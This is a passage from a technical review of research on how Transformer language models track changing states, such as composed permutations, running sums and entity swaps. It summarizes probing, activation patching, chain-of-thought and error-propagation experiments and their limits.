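### Why some Transformers learn the task and others fail

Transformers learn A5 in one study and fail on swaps in another, but the studies differ in how much of the state the training data reveals.

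| Study | Operations | State shown in training | Did Transformers learn the lengths in training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merrill and colleagues | A5 | all of it, at every position | yes, with enough layers |
| StateBench paper | swaps and overwrites | all of it, once at the end | not completely |
| Siems and colleagues, fine-tuned | swaps of five variables | part of it, every 1 to 4 commands | only with frequent reveals |
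| Siems and colleagues, from scratch | permutations of five variables | part of it, every 1 to 8 commands | no |

Labeling every position trains the model on easy predictions as well as hard ones. The first label depends on one operation and the second on two, so a model that can compose ten operations needs to handle only one more to predict the next label. If even the shortest labeled product involves many operations, a model that can compose only two or three does no better than chance, so training has little partial success to build on.

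Ebrahimi and colleagues provide the cleanest test of how labels affect learning, because they varied the labels and kept the task and model the same. Their six-layer Transformer learned parity on lists of up to 20 bits from 2,000 training lists when every position had a label. When only the final answer had a label, it failed even with all of the roughly 2.1 million lists available for training.

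However, Transformers can learn some tasks from sparse labels. The StateBench Transformers had labels only for the final state and still learned the overwrite problems, where a variable's value depends on a single earlier line. Training with labels at every position can also fail, as it did on sums modulo 5 with up to 30 numbers. Labels at every position seem to matter most when the answer depends on many operations and the model has enough layers to combine them.

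The number of examples may explain part of the remaining disagreement. Siems and colleagues' four stages contain 60,000 sessions, with about 480,000 revealed values in total. Ebrahimi and colleagues' Transformer needed 2 million lists, with about 22 million labels, to learn sums modulo 5 with up to 20 numbers. The comparison is loose because the models and formats differ, but the larger Transformer might have learned S5 from many more sessions. Siems and colleagues' experiment does show that the Transformer learns this task far less efficiently than the recurrent model.

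### What small models can show about large ones

Successes carry over to larger models more readily than failures do. If a six-layer Transformer can learn a task, weights that solve it also exist for a larger one, which could in principle contain the smaller network. A failure shows only that a particular model did not learn the task from a particular amount of data. Ebrahimi and colleagues' six-layer model has only about 5 million parameters in its layers, and current language models have many more layers and much wider ones.

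If a small model learns the task, this shows only that a larger model could learn it. A small model trained only on permutations can use all its layers to compose them, whereas a language model also needs those layers to process everything else in its text. A language model's training data also rarely includes documents that give the full state after every operation. Experiments that reveal the state only occasionally are therefore a better guide to pretraining on ordinary code than those with a label at every position.

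The differences between formats are more likely than the sample counts to hold for larger models, because writing out intermediate states reduces the depth that a Transformer of any size needs. The poor results for single-pass tracking are therefore a bad guide to how a large model performs when it can write those states down.

Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that their findings may help explain why language models become less accurate in long contexts, and that agents that operate robots or computer interfaces could struggle even more. Both suggestions go well beyond the evidence from short lists of numbers. The StateBench models lost accuracy on long write-once problems, which have no changing state to track, so long contexts can also cause errors for other reasons.

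Qwen3-0.6B is the only model in these experiments that was pretrained on a large body of text. It still needed frequent reveals, so pretraining alone does not remove the difficulty at that size. Because Siems and colleagues fine-tuned no other pretrained model, their results cannot show whether one ten or a hundred times as large would need reveals less often.

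## How trained Transformers compute the product internally

Two models can score equally well on lists of shuffles but compute their answers differently, so researchers examine the vectors inside the model to tell the methods apart. Li and colleagues did this for Transformers that predict products in S3 and S5. The models consistently combined stretches of the list in parallel, as an associative scan does, and none followed the list one shuffle at a time. Some worked out the parity first.

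### Probing and patching

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts a quantity from a model's internal vectors. Li and colleagues trained linear probes on the vectors of a single layer to predict either the state or its parity, then tested them on new lists. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain the quantity in a simple form, but the model may not use it.

*Activation patching* tests what the output depends on. The list 42315, 12534, 21345 ends in BDAEC. If 12345, which changes nothing, replaces the first shuffle, the list ends in BADEC. The researcher runs the model on this corrupted list and overwrites some of its vectors with those from the original, or clean, run. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The effect of the patch is

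effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted).

An effect near 1 means the patch restores the clean answer, and an effect near 0 means the patch makes no difference. Li and colleagues mostly used *prefix patching*, which overwrites, at one layer, every position from the start of the list up to a chosen point. The shortest prefix that restores the clean answer shows how far along the list the effect of the first shuffle has moved by that layer.

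### Four candidate algorithms

Li and colleagues compared their models with four algorithms. The *sequential* algorithm adds one shuffle to the state in each layer. The *parallel* algorithm finds every state within a fixed number of layers, which is possible for S3 but probably not for S5. The *associative* algorithm is the scan, which combines stretches of shuffles, doubling their length in each round. The *parity-associative* algorithm finds the parity in a few early layers and uses the scan for the rest of the state.

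The table shows what each predicts for eight shuffles, assuming every layer completes one step. Where there are four numbers, they are the predictions before the first layer and after layers 1, 2 and 3.

| Algorithm | Shortest prefix that restores the clean answer | States a probe can read |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Parallel | 1, then all 8 once the computation is complete | few, then all 8 |
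| Associative | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4, 8 |
| Parity-associative | all 8 for the parity after a few layers; 1, 2, 4, 8 for the rest | 1, 2, 4, 8, but the parity of all 8 after a few layers |

### Two mechanisms

For each group, Li and colleagues generated a million different lists of 100 permutations and kept a tenth for analysis. In most experiments, they fine-tuned Pythia-160M, a pretrained 12-layer language model, to predict the correct state at every position.

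On both groups, some models matched the associative pattern and others the parity-associative one, even when the runs differed only in the order of the training data. Probing and patching always agreed on a model's category. In the associative models, attention formed a rough tree, with later layers reaching further back. The parity-associative models had *parity heads*, attention heads that attend mainly to odd permutations. In one parity-associative S3 model, the clearest parity head favoured odd permutations at 90% of the list lengths tested, while no head in an associative model did so at more than 6%.

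Patching showed the parity stage directly. When the clean and corrupted lists had the same parity, parity-associative models behaved like associative ones. When the parities differed, patching a prefix in the middle layers restored part of the right answer but left its parity wrong, because the model had already computed the parity from the corrupted list. Probes also supported this account. At about the second layer of the S3 models, they gave the correct state a probability of one third, as expected if only the parity can be read from the vectors, since three of the six states share it.

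The lack of a sequential mechanism is not very surprising, because twelve layers that each add one shuffle reach only the thirteenth state. A model that gets all 100 states right must therefore do something else. The lack of a parallel mechanism for S3 is more informative because constant depth is enough in theory, although the construction described earlier uses 16 layers.

Li and colleagues stress that the patterns are necessary but not sufficient signs of an algorithm. A network that combined three stretches at a time, or ran several overlapping scans, could produce similar curves. The attention trees contain redundant and crossing branches, which Li and colleagues suspect come from several trees laid over one another.

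A failed probe doesn't prove that information is missing, either. In some associative models, a linear probe could read the final state but not its parity. The state determines the parity, so the information was there, but not in a linearly separable form.

### Where accuracy drops

The models were almost always right on lists up to a length close to that of the training lists, and then their accuracy fell steeply. Li and colleagues define the *cutoff length* as the point at which accuracy falls below 98%. State and parity have the same cutoff in associative models, but parity-associative models still get the parity right on somewhat longer lists where they get the state wrong. Parity-associative models also tend to generalize less well overall.

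This steep drop does not look like compounding error. With a constant error rate per step, a model that is 98% accurate at length 100 would still be 96% accurate at length 200. Both mechanisms also compute the states inside the network without reading back earlier answers, so a wrong prediction isn't an input to the next one.

Li and colleagues found that parity-associative models have trouble carrying out the scan robustly. The algebra of the task suggests one reason. In the S3 models, the part of the state other than its parity sorts the six states into three pairs, each with one even and one odd member, for example {123, 213}, {231, 321} and {312, 132}. Suppose the model knows that the left half of a list gives 231 or 321 and the right half gives 123 or 213. If the right half is 123, the product is 231 or 321. If it is 213, the product is 132 or 312, so knowing the pair for each half isn't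 enough to determine the pair for the product.

So the model cannot combine two pairs without the parity of the right half. The parity it computed early covers everything from the start of the list, so the model has to subtract one running parity from another to get the parity of a stretch. *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves that, in general, a partial description of the state can be combined across stretches only if the states that share the identity's description form a *normal subgroup*. This is a subgroup whose members give the same set of results whether they act before or after another permutation. Neither S3 nor S5 has a normal subgroup with two members, so no such pairing can be combined without the parity. An associative model avoids the problem because it combines complete permutations.

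### Which mechanism forms

The two mechanisms can be told apart early in training. In associative models, accuracy on parity and on the full state improves together. Parity-associative models first learn the parity for all 100 positions, then the states. They usually take longer to converge than associative models and end with a higher loss.

Parity is an easy first step because it needs few layers. Kozachinskiy and Steifer (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, prove that computing it requires at least two layers. They also construct a four-layer Transformer that computes it with ordinary softmax attention and a single position encoding for all lengths. Li and colleagues located the parity computation at roughly layers 2 to 5, which is consistent with these results. Hahn and Rofin's theory that parity is hard to learn does not rule out that these models learned it, because they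 had 900,000 training lists with a label at every position.

Model size had little effect on which mechanism formed. Architecture and starting weights mattered more. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the associative and parity-associative mechanisms, with or without pretraining. Pythia models tended to learn the associative mechanism if they were pretrained and the parity-associative one if they started from random weights.

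Li and colleagues then steered models with an intermediate task before the main training on S3:

| Intermediate task | Resulting mechanism |
|---|---|
| Predict whether the product is odd or even | parity-associative, even in pretrained Pythia models |
| Predict the next symbol in documents with topic-like patterns of S3 symbols | associative |
| Predict the next symbol in random S3 documents | no change in the proportions |

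The random documents, used as a control, suggest that the patterns in the text mattered, not just the additional training. Training an early layer to reveal the parity also encouraged the parity-associative mechanism. The resulting models usually generalized better if that layer also had to retain the current operation. This fits the algebra above, since a scan needs more than the running parity.

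These comparisons rest on weaker evidence than the detailed analysis, because Li and colleagues classified the models by their accuracy at different sequence lengths after 10,000 training steps and did not repeat the full probing and patching. Here, a "parity-associative" model is one that predicts parity accurately at longer lengths than it predicts the state.

### When the list outgrows the layers

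A scan over 100 shuffles needs seven rounds, which fit into 12 layers if each round takes one layer. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) cites a proof by Fagnou and colleagues that an entity-tracking task with n state changes requires log n + 1 layers, which is about 7.6 for n = 100 using base-2 logarithms.

Twelve layers could handle 4,096 shuffles at one layer per round, so a cutoff near 100 would not come from a lack of depth. But if a trained model uses two layers per round, it has only six rounds, enough for 64 shuffles. The cutoff alone doesn't show whether the model ran out of layers or never learned to use its later layers for longer lists.

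Some models can add a round when the list gets longer, as an experiment by Li and colleagues shows. They trained five GPT-2 models on the first 10 positions of S3 lists, then on the first 25, the first 50 and all 100. After the 25-position stage, all five models were perfect at that length. The two that learned the associative algorithm could already handle 50 positions before training on them, while the three that learned the parity-associative algorithm could not.

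Extra width is a poor substitute for depth. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Sequential Group Composition* that the two-layer networks they study need a width that grows exponentially with the length of the list to learn the task perfectly.

Zhang and Li trained small Transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 100 operations from many groups, again with a label at every position. At one layer per round, four layers cover only 16 operations, so a four-layer model is too shallow for the full list. The models learned the exact state only for a short stretch at the start. After that, they identified a class of possible states and gave each one nearly equal probability.

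| Group | What the model still tracks | States left in the class | Exact accuracy when the class is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | parity | 3 | 33% |
| A4 | one of three classes | 4 | 25% |
| S4 | parity | 12 | 8.3% |
| S5 | parity | 60 | 1.7% |
| A5 | nothing | 60 | 1.7% |

The accuracy is one divided by the number of states still possible. An S5 model that has lost the arrangement but kept the parity therefore scores twice the 0.83% chance level, while an A5 model has no parity information to use and scores at chance.

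Zhang and Li also rearranged the operations in the input. Past the initial stretch, this hardly changed the models' predictions, which suggests that the models relied little on order. Zhang and Li prove that, for lists of at least three operations, the state's class is the most that counts alone can reveal on every list. For S3, S4 and S5, the class is the parity. The counts can reveal more about particular lists. For example, if every operation leaves the state unchanged, the counts give the exact state. When operations are drawn at random from the whole group, this extra information shrinks towards zero as the lists get longer. A few Transformers did better. One three-layer model, trained only on odd permutations in S4, sorted the 24 states into six classes of four, which requires some information about order.

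Longer training did not remove the limit. One four-layer S4 model trained for five million updates, versus at most about 148,000 in the main comparison, but its accuracy still stayed at or above 75% only through the first nine positions. On positions 17 to 100, it got the parity right 99.7% of the time but picked the right state within that parity only 8.3% of the time.

Nine is less than 16, so lack of depth may not be the whole explanation. Zhang and Li looked for another explanation in the training signal. Each list pushes the model towards one member of the class, so lists with different members push in different directions. In nine models, these pushes almost cancelled at position 40, leaving 0.8 to 3.3% of their combined size. But intervening on the gradients did not extend the exact stretch, so it is unclear whether the cancellation keeps the models from improving.

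### When the model writes out the states

Transformers that use a chain of thought compute the product differently. In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained a GPT-2-style Transformer to write the state after every operation in A5. Patching showed that the feedforward networks do most of the computation. Some attention heads bring the next operation to the position of the last written state, and the late feedforward layers produce the new state. Forner and colleagues built the same division between finding an operation and applying it into their simplified model.

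The late layers resemble a multiplication table. A5 has 3,600 combinations of state and operation, and 60 of them lead to any given next state. Zhang and colleagues found that 90% of the neurons in the last feedforward layer each became active mainly for combinations that produce one particular next state. This layer contributed 72% of the increase in the correct state's score.

Training on chains with some states left out changed the computation again. Probes could then read the next three states, with later states appearing in deeper layers. The model had learned to compose up to three operations before writing a state, a small example of the trade-off between depth and text described earlier.

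The table needs a correct input. Changing an earlier written state had almost no effect on the next prediction, but changing the last one reduced accuracy to 1.7%. Training on chains with such errors raised accuracy to 89.6%. Probes of the retrained model found the true previous state in its vectors despite the wrong token in the text. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model retrieves this state from the vectors at the previous step, where it had computed the right state before the wrong token appeared. This repair would work if someone else altered the text, but if the model's own computation were wrong, those vectors would presumably contain the same error.

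Even with the states written out, accuracy fell sharply on lists of more than 20 operations, the maximum length in training. A list counted as correct only if every state was right.

| Operations | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists correct | 99% | 98.3% | 86.8% | 52.7% | 24% | 8.8% | 0% |

A likely cause of this drop is difficulty finding the right operation in a longer prompt, though Zhang and colleagues did not establish this. Depth cannot explain the drop, because each written state requires only one composition. A constant error rate per operation cannot explain it either, since it would lower accuracy only from 99% at 20 operations to 98.8% at 25. Diluted attention, which makes the right operation harder to find, also sets the limit in the one-layer model of *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization*,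 where repeated training on the model's own longer chains doubles the solvable length at each stage.

### Pretrained models and plain language

Ordinary text describes changes in words and may ask about only one object at the end. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied pretrained models on stories about seven boxes, with instructions such as "Move the apple in Box 0 to Box 1". In CodeLlama-13B, probes at the last token before the answer predicted whether an object was in the queried box with nearly 90% accuracy, where chance is about 50%. Probes for the location of every object stayed below 30% accuracy. The model gathered the relevant mentions in parallel once it reached the question. The box's earlier contents did not appear in earlier layers, as they would have if the model had replayed the changes layer by layer.

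Tang and colleagues suspect that this differs from the scan because their instructions name the objects. A model can find the apple by looking for sentences about it. A list of swaps gives only positions, so the model has to compose the swaps to learn which item moved.

In the same study, probes found information the model didn't use. After an instruction to remove an object from a box, probes could detect the removal at both the object's name and the box number, and more accurately at the box number. But erasing the signal brought the object back into the answer only when it was erased at the object's name. The model was marking the object as removed regardless of the box.

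This predicted a mistake that the original test could not reveal. If the hat is in Box 3 and the text says to remove it from Box 0, the hat should stay there in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left it out of Box 3 in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%.

Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, tested four Gemma and Llama models on a swap. In their example, Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy, and the models must say what R contains after the items in R and S are swapped. The models appeared to keep the original arrangement rather than store a new one. When asked about R, they redirected the search to S and retrieved the sock from its first mention.

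In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer 89% of the questions, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads. Oh and Demberg then transferred only the attention pattern of one group of heads from a prompt in which the answer was at a different place in the list. This raised the score of the object at that place in the original prompt by 6.79, but the score of an object found only in the other prompt by just 0.26. These heads therefore pass on the answer's position in the list rather than the identity of the object there. The set of 38 heads may be incomplete, since other heads could serve as backups.

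Redirecting the search works for one swap but becomes harder with several. If the text swaps R and S and then S and T, a question about T leads back to S, then to R and the rabbit. Each redirection depends on the one after it in the text, so a long list needs either many layers in sequence or a way to compose the swaps first. Oh and Demberg tested more boxes and an additional distractor swap, but not long chains of dependent swaps.

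## Experiments that correct or corrupt the model's earlier output

Researchers replace a model's earlier output with correct text, or put errors into it, and then let the model continue. They do this to find out which part of a step failed and whether one mistake made the next more likely, which they can't tell from a wrong final state alone.

### Supplying the correct command

Rahmani took the first approach with the Code World Model (CWM), a language model from Meta's research lab FAIR. Each test program gives the variables a to e a starting number, then reassigns all five at once on every line:

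```
a, b, c, d, e = c, e, b, a, d
```

This line puts the old value of c into a, the old value of e into b, and so on, turning ABCDE into CEBAD. Each program has 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 such lines, and a run counts as correct only if all five final values are right.

For every shuffle, CWM has to copy the next command from the program into its trace and then work out the new state.

Accuracy fell as the programs got longer. The paper describes a collapse beyond 64 lines, and in a companion blog post Rahmani gives an accuracy of zero from 64 lines on. Most failures began with a wrong command, as in this example with three variables:

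| Step | Command | State after it |
|---|---|---|
| start | none | 6, 6, 8 |
| first command | b, c, a | 6, 8, 6 |
| second command, as CWM wrote it | c, a, b | 6, 6, 8 |
| second command, as in the program | b, a, c | 8, 6, 6 |

In the third row, CWM miscopied the command, then correctly updated the state for the command it had written. The error carried into every later state.

Rahmani then used teacher forcing, supplying the correct command at each step so that CWM only had to predict the state. Accuracy at 128 lines was 90%.

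These tests do not show why copying fails, but repeated commands are a plausible cause. Transformers often copy by finding the text they copied last and continuing with whatever follows it. If each line is chosen at random from the 120 possible commands, the chance that a given line's command also appears elsewhere in the program is 6% with 8 lines, 41% with 64 and 65% with 128. A model that finds its place by the last command alone would often have more than one candidate for the next line.

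### What 90% at 128 steps implies

If every step has the same chance of success and no error is undone, the formula p^t gives a per-step accuracy of 0.9^(1/128), or about 0.9992. That is one wrong update in about 1,200, and a horizon length of about 840 steps. By the same formula, an unaided accuracy below 5% at 64 lines would require errors on at least 4.6% of steps, more than 50 times the rate above. Nearly all of these would be copying errors.

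The figure of 0.9992 depends on what teacher forcing supplies, which Rahmani describes in two ways. In the paper, it supplies only the command, so CWM still builds each state on the one it wrote before. In the blog post, teacher forcing also inserts the correct state after each command. If the blog post is right, the final state shows only whether the last update was correct, and 90% is the accuracy of a single step. A model with that accuracy would complete eight unaided steps correctly only 43% of the time even if it copied perfectly, so state updates would be a major source of failure.

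The blog post reports about 90% accuracy for programs of 64 lines or more. A constant per-line error rate that gives 90% at 128 lines would give 95% at 64, so a flat curve would fit the second description slightly better, but the reported figures are too rough to be sure.

Rahmani concludes that Transformers can track state "for hundreds of steps" if the commands are correct, but the data stop at 128 steps. If per-step accuracy stayed at 0.9992 in longer text, overall accuracy would drop to about 66% after 500 steps and 44% after 1,000. The result doesn't conflict with the limit on a single pass, because the trace is a chain of thought that includes the full state after every command.

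The program printed in the paper is somewhat easier than S5. It starts from the values 8, 4, 7, 8 and 7, so only 30 of the 120 arrangements are distinguishable, and a random guess is right one time in 30. The fourth command swaps c and e when both hold 8, so a model could skip it without making an error. If CWM read a value from a randomly chosen wrong variable, it would still write the right number one time in five. Such repeats are probably common, since five random digits include at least one repeat about 70% of the time. But four out of five wrong lookups still make the state incorrect, so repeated values cannot account for much of the 90%.

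The type of value matters more. In another test, Rahmani had CWM apply nested functions to strings, using only functions that CWM got right at least 90% of the time on their own. CWM's average accuracy on these single functions was 95.3%, which predicts 79% for a chain of five, but the measured accuracy was 25%. With numbers, lists and other types, CWM got every chain of five right, though there were only ten tests per type. Rahmani attributes the difference to the way models split text into tokens, which can change after each string operation. Shuffles of small whole numbers avoid this problem, so the S5 result is little evidence of how well CWM tracks programs whose state consists of text.

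### Errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues tested whether errors in a model's history cause new ones. Their prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn the user sends one word, and the model adds the word's number to a running total. If the user sends "alarm" (88) and then "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57.

The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning first. All the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models except the two smallest, which have 4 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect in the first turn. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without an error in fewer than half of its runs.

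When each part of the step was tested alone, the models looked up words almost perfectly over many turns and added pairs of numbers equally well. Their accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and only had to maintain the total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Unlike CWM, which mostly failed to copy the next operation, these models could find each number but became unreliable when they also had to carry a total forward.

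Per-step accuracy fell over the course of a run. This measure doesn't depend on whether the previous total was right, so inherited errors don't explain the decline. The growing length of the conversation or the errors it contained could still have caused it. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues wrote artificial histories in which a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100.

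With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length does some harm by itself. Scale largely removed this effect, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 with a correct history. But accuracy fell in these models too as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Since every history had the same number of turns, the errors must have caused the additional drop. This is the evidence for self-conditioning, and it shows that using a larger model is not enough to prevent it.

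Sinha and colleagues suggest that the cause is how language models learn. Training rewards a model for predicting the most likely continuation of a text, and a conversation full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another one. The same tendency helps when a prompt contains correct examples to imitate.

*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents, which are models that act by calling software tools. Small models became more likely to repeat a tool call after seeing it fail. A second failure of the same call raised the log-likelihood of another repeat by 3.33, making it about 28 times as likely. An error message that quoted the failed call roughly doubled the likelihood of a repeat. The paper attributes the effect mainly to the wording of the call in the context, which fits the idea that models continue the text they see.

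Sinha and colleagues also examined annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld resembled self-conditioning. These percentages are rough, because deciding whether an agent's step was correct requires judgement and nobody varied the errors while holding the rest of the task constant.

### Why the thinking models were unaffected

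*Thinking models* learn through reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before they answer. The Qwen3 models showed no self-conditioning when Sinha and colleagues turned thinking on. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards correct results, so it may weaken the model's habit of producing a likely continuation. Alternatively, the model may work on each turn more independently because the software deletes its reasoning from earlier turns. In the reasoning that the researchers inspected, the models did not refer to their earlier answers.

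That observation makes the scores harder to interpret. A model that ignores its earlier answers has to add up all the words sent so far, and if it does so correctly, it gets the true total. If the previous total was wrong, the general definition of a correct update would count this as a mistake, because the new total does not follow from the previous one. The stable accuracy therefore shows either that the models recovered the true state from the conversation or that they reliably added the next number to a wrong total, depending on which total counted as right.

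Experiments with ordinary chain of thought do not separate the two explanations. Gemma 3 models whose history contained program-generated reasoning still became less accurate as errors accumulated. But these models differed from the thinking models in both respects, because they lacked the same reinforcement learning and their old reasoning stayed in the context. When Sinha and colleagues removed the old reasoning, the models stopped writing reasoning at all.

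In another experiment, Gemma 3 12B could see only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it could see, the longer it lasted. A shorter window removes text as well as errors, so this experiment does not show how much of the benefit came from removing errors. The experiments with artificial histories measure the effect of errors better because they hold the number of turns constant.

The window works because the model needs only the latest total and the next word. Similarly, a shuffle task requires only the latest state and the next shuffle if each shuffle arrives in its own turn. If the prompt lists all the shuffles at the start, the software would have to keep that list in the window and could delete only old states. In either case, if the window contains one wrong state and nothing earlier, the model cannot notice the mistake.

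Asking the models to check their work was less effective. Sinha and colleagues instructed them to verify the previous total at each turn and, if necessary, recalculate the whole sum. Gemma 3 models with chain of thought improved at first, but the extra text filled their context sooner, and accuracy then dropped sharply. The thinking Qwen3 models hardly improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

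### From sums to shuffles

These results apply only partly to permutations. The order of the numbers does not affect a sum, and constant-depth threshold circuits can add a whole list at once. At turn 100, a Transformer could in principle add all 100 numbers in a single pass without using any of its earlier answers. It probably cannot compose an arbitrarily long list of five-item shuffles in a single pass, so for those it has to rely on a state it has written.

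In a permutation task, errors in the history could be more harmful because the model has no shortcut around a wrong last state, or less harmful because it has no reason to consult older ones. In the small Transformer that Zhang, Du and colleagues trained on A5, only changes to the last written state ruined the next prediction, so the model inherited errors but showed little sign of self-conditioning. Unlike Qwen3 and Gemma 3, it was trained only on this task, so it had never seen the varied text in which one mistake makes another more likely.

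Sinha and colleagues also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Among the thinking models of 2025, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six.

Because addition is parallelizable, a future model could learn to do long sums in one pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are closer to shuffling cups because order matters. Suitable matrices with entries reduced modulo 5 form a non-solvable group with 120 members, so by Barrington's theorem the general problem is at least as hard as composing permutations in S5. The models needed written reasoning to multiply even two matrices, and with it they could multiply many more.

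A single product needs little sequential depth, so the failure on two matrices must have another cause. Each step takes two lookups, eight multiplications and four additions, all before the model writes anything. Shuffling five cups requires no arithmetic, so each step is easier, even though long lists of shuffles are harder to parallelize.

GPT-5's result on sums did not carry over to Rahmani's programs, where its accuracy fell quickly between 8 and 128 lines. The comparison is loose because Rahmani prompted GPT-5 to trace each step but output only the five final values, with a limit of 16,384 tokens, and required all five to be right.

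### Errors that spread without causing new ones

A model can carry an error forward without becoming less accurate at each step. Serval showed this with Qwen3-8B, which had to number each record in a list. At some point after step 100, Serval raised one of the numbers in the model's own history by 10. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and correctly added one each time, so every later count was wrong.

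Serval then repeated the runs with a reminder of the true count before each new record, and all 20 returned to the right number within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable in a separate test that also added irrelevant text. Serval gave this reminder one step after the model's first counting error. Of the 15 runs with such an error, five never recovered and four recovered but later went wrong again. A model can therefore keep following its own wrong number even when that number has only just appeared.

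A shuffle chain should behave like the counter, because each new state depends on the last one. In ordinary written reasoning, an error is less likely to change the final answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, changed one step and had the model continue from there. According to a judge model, the error led to a wrong answer in 27.8% of cases. The tested model corrected the error in 26.9% and reached the right answer without mentioning it in 45.3%.

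These shares depend on the classification method, since simple rules put the first figure at 43.0%. Most answers survived under either method. Many chains of thought evidently contain steps that the answer does not need or that the model can reconstruct from the question.

### A false fact in a simulated company

Errors might spread less if a model did not have to take its own predictions as input. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, tested this on CEO-Bench, a business simulation with weekly steps. Their 4-billion-parameter models received a text description of a company and its planned decisions for up to ten weeks, and had to predict the company's cash, individual subscribers, enterprise seats and open issues.

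Wang and colleagues' recursive model predicts one week at a time, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. Their non-recursive model writes the changes for all the weeks in one pass, and an ordinary program applies them to the starting description. They inserted the false statement that the company was losing an extra $5,000 a week, then measured how far each model's score fell on a scale of 0 to 100.

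| Model | Points lost, 1 week ahead | 5 weeks | 10 weeks | Average over ten horizons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 8.0 | 11.3 | 12.0 | 11.1 |
| Non-recursive, trained on a stronger model's examples | 6.1 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Non-recursive, with additional reinforcement learning | 3.0 | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1.7 |

A false statement about something outside the four scored quantities had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues say the results are consistent with errors spreading through recursion but do not establish the mechanism.

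Recursion can explain only part of the difference. A one-week forecast uses no earlier prediction, yet the recursive model already loses 8.0 points at that horizon, compared with 6.1 and 3.0 for the other models. Its average loss over all horizons is only about 3 points higher. The last model in the table was also trained with rewards that the recursive model did not receive, so its greater resistance to the false statement may come from training.

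The initial loss is also surprisingly large. The score averages the relative errors of the four predicted quantities, so for a company with $800,000 in cash, a $5,000 error would lower the score by about 0.16 points. Unless most of the companies had very little cash, the false statement must have made the predictions worse by far more than its direct effect on the accounts.

A comparison without false statements gives clearer evidence about recursion. Here both types of model had the same training:

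| Model | Score, 1 week ahead | 5 weeks | 10 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 92.2 | 82.8 | 72.2 |
| Non-recursive | 92.8 | 87.5 | 76.8 |

The models perform almost equally at one week but differ by about five points at five and ten weeks, as expected if reading back imperfect predictions hurts performance.

The non-recursive method would not remove the problem for shuffles, because the model still generates its changes one token at a time and can read those it has already written. With five cups, a change such as "position 1 now holds C" depends on where the previous changes left C, so a wrong entry would cause errors in later ones, just as a wrong state does in an ordinary chain. The company forecasts are less vulnerable because many facts about a company stay the same from week to week, and the program copies those forward exactly.

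### When the state exists outside the text

Removing errors from the history helped on the running sum, where the total exists only in the conversation. But an agent may also have changed a file or database, and correcting the text does not undo that change. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) studied 319 situations in which an agent had entered a wrong value while filling in a plan. They had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue from that point with different versions of the history, and measured the share of the next few entries that ended up correct.

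| Change to the history | Correct entries | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 66% | 51% with a note of equal length and no information |
| A rewritten record in which the agent appears to have entered the right value | 44% | 50% with the original record |

Both changes show the model the right value, but only the note makes clear that the plan still contains the wrong one. The note also came from the user, whereas the rewritten record appeared as the agent's own action, so honesty may not fully explain the difference.

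In a second test, Pakhomov and colleagues varied whether a database change had really happened. If it had not, a message reporting success lowered the task completion rate to 28%, compared with 45% for a message reporting failure. If it had, the success message raised the rate from 38% to 49%.

The same distinction would matter for a model that tracks shuffles using a stored arrangement. If the stored arrangement is BEDAC and the true one is BDAEC, writing BDAEC into the conversation corrects the text but leaves the stored arrangement wrong. The next shuffle would act on BEDAC, and the text and the stored arrangement would still differ after every operation.

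## How limited context and added text degrade tracking

When a model writes out every state, its text grows with the list of shuffles, and a long text can cause errors in three ways. The text may exceed the allowed length. The model may use an old state or the wrong shuffle because many of them look similar. Unrelated text may interfere with the value the model carries forward. A plot of accuracy against length does not separate these effects, although each needs a different remedy.

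### Running out of room

A language model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, its *context window*, and the software usually also caps how many it may generate. If each shuffle takes r tokens in the prompt and w tokens of written working, a list of t shuffles needs

(r + w)·t tokens in the window, including w·t tokens of output.

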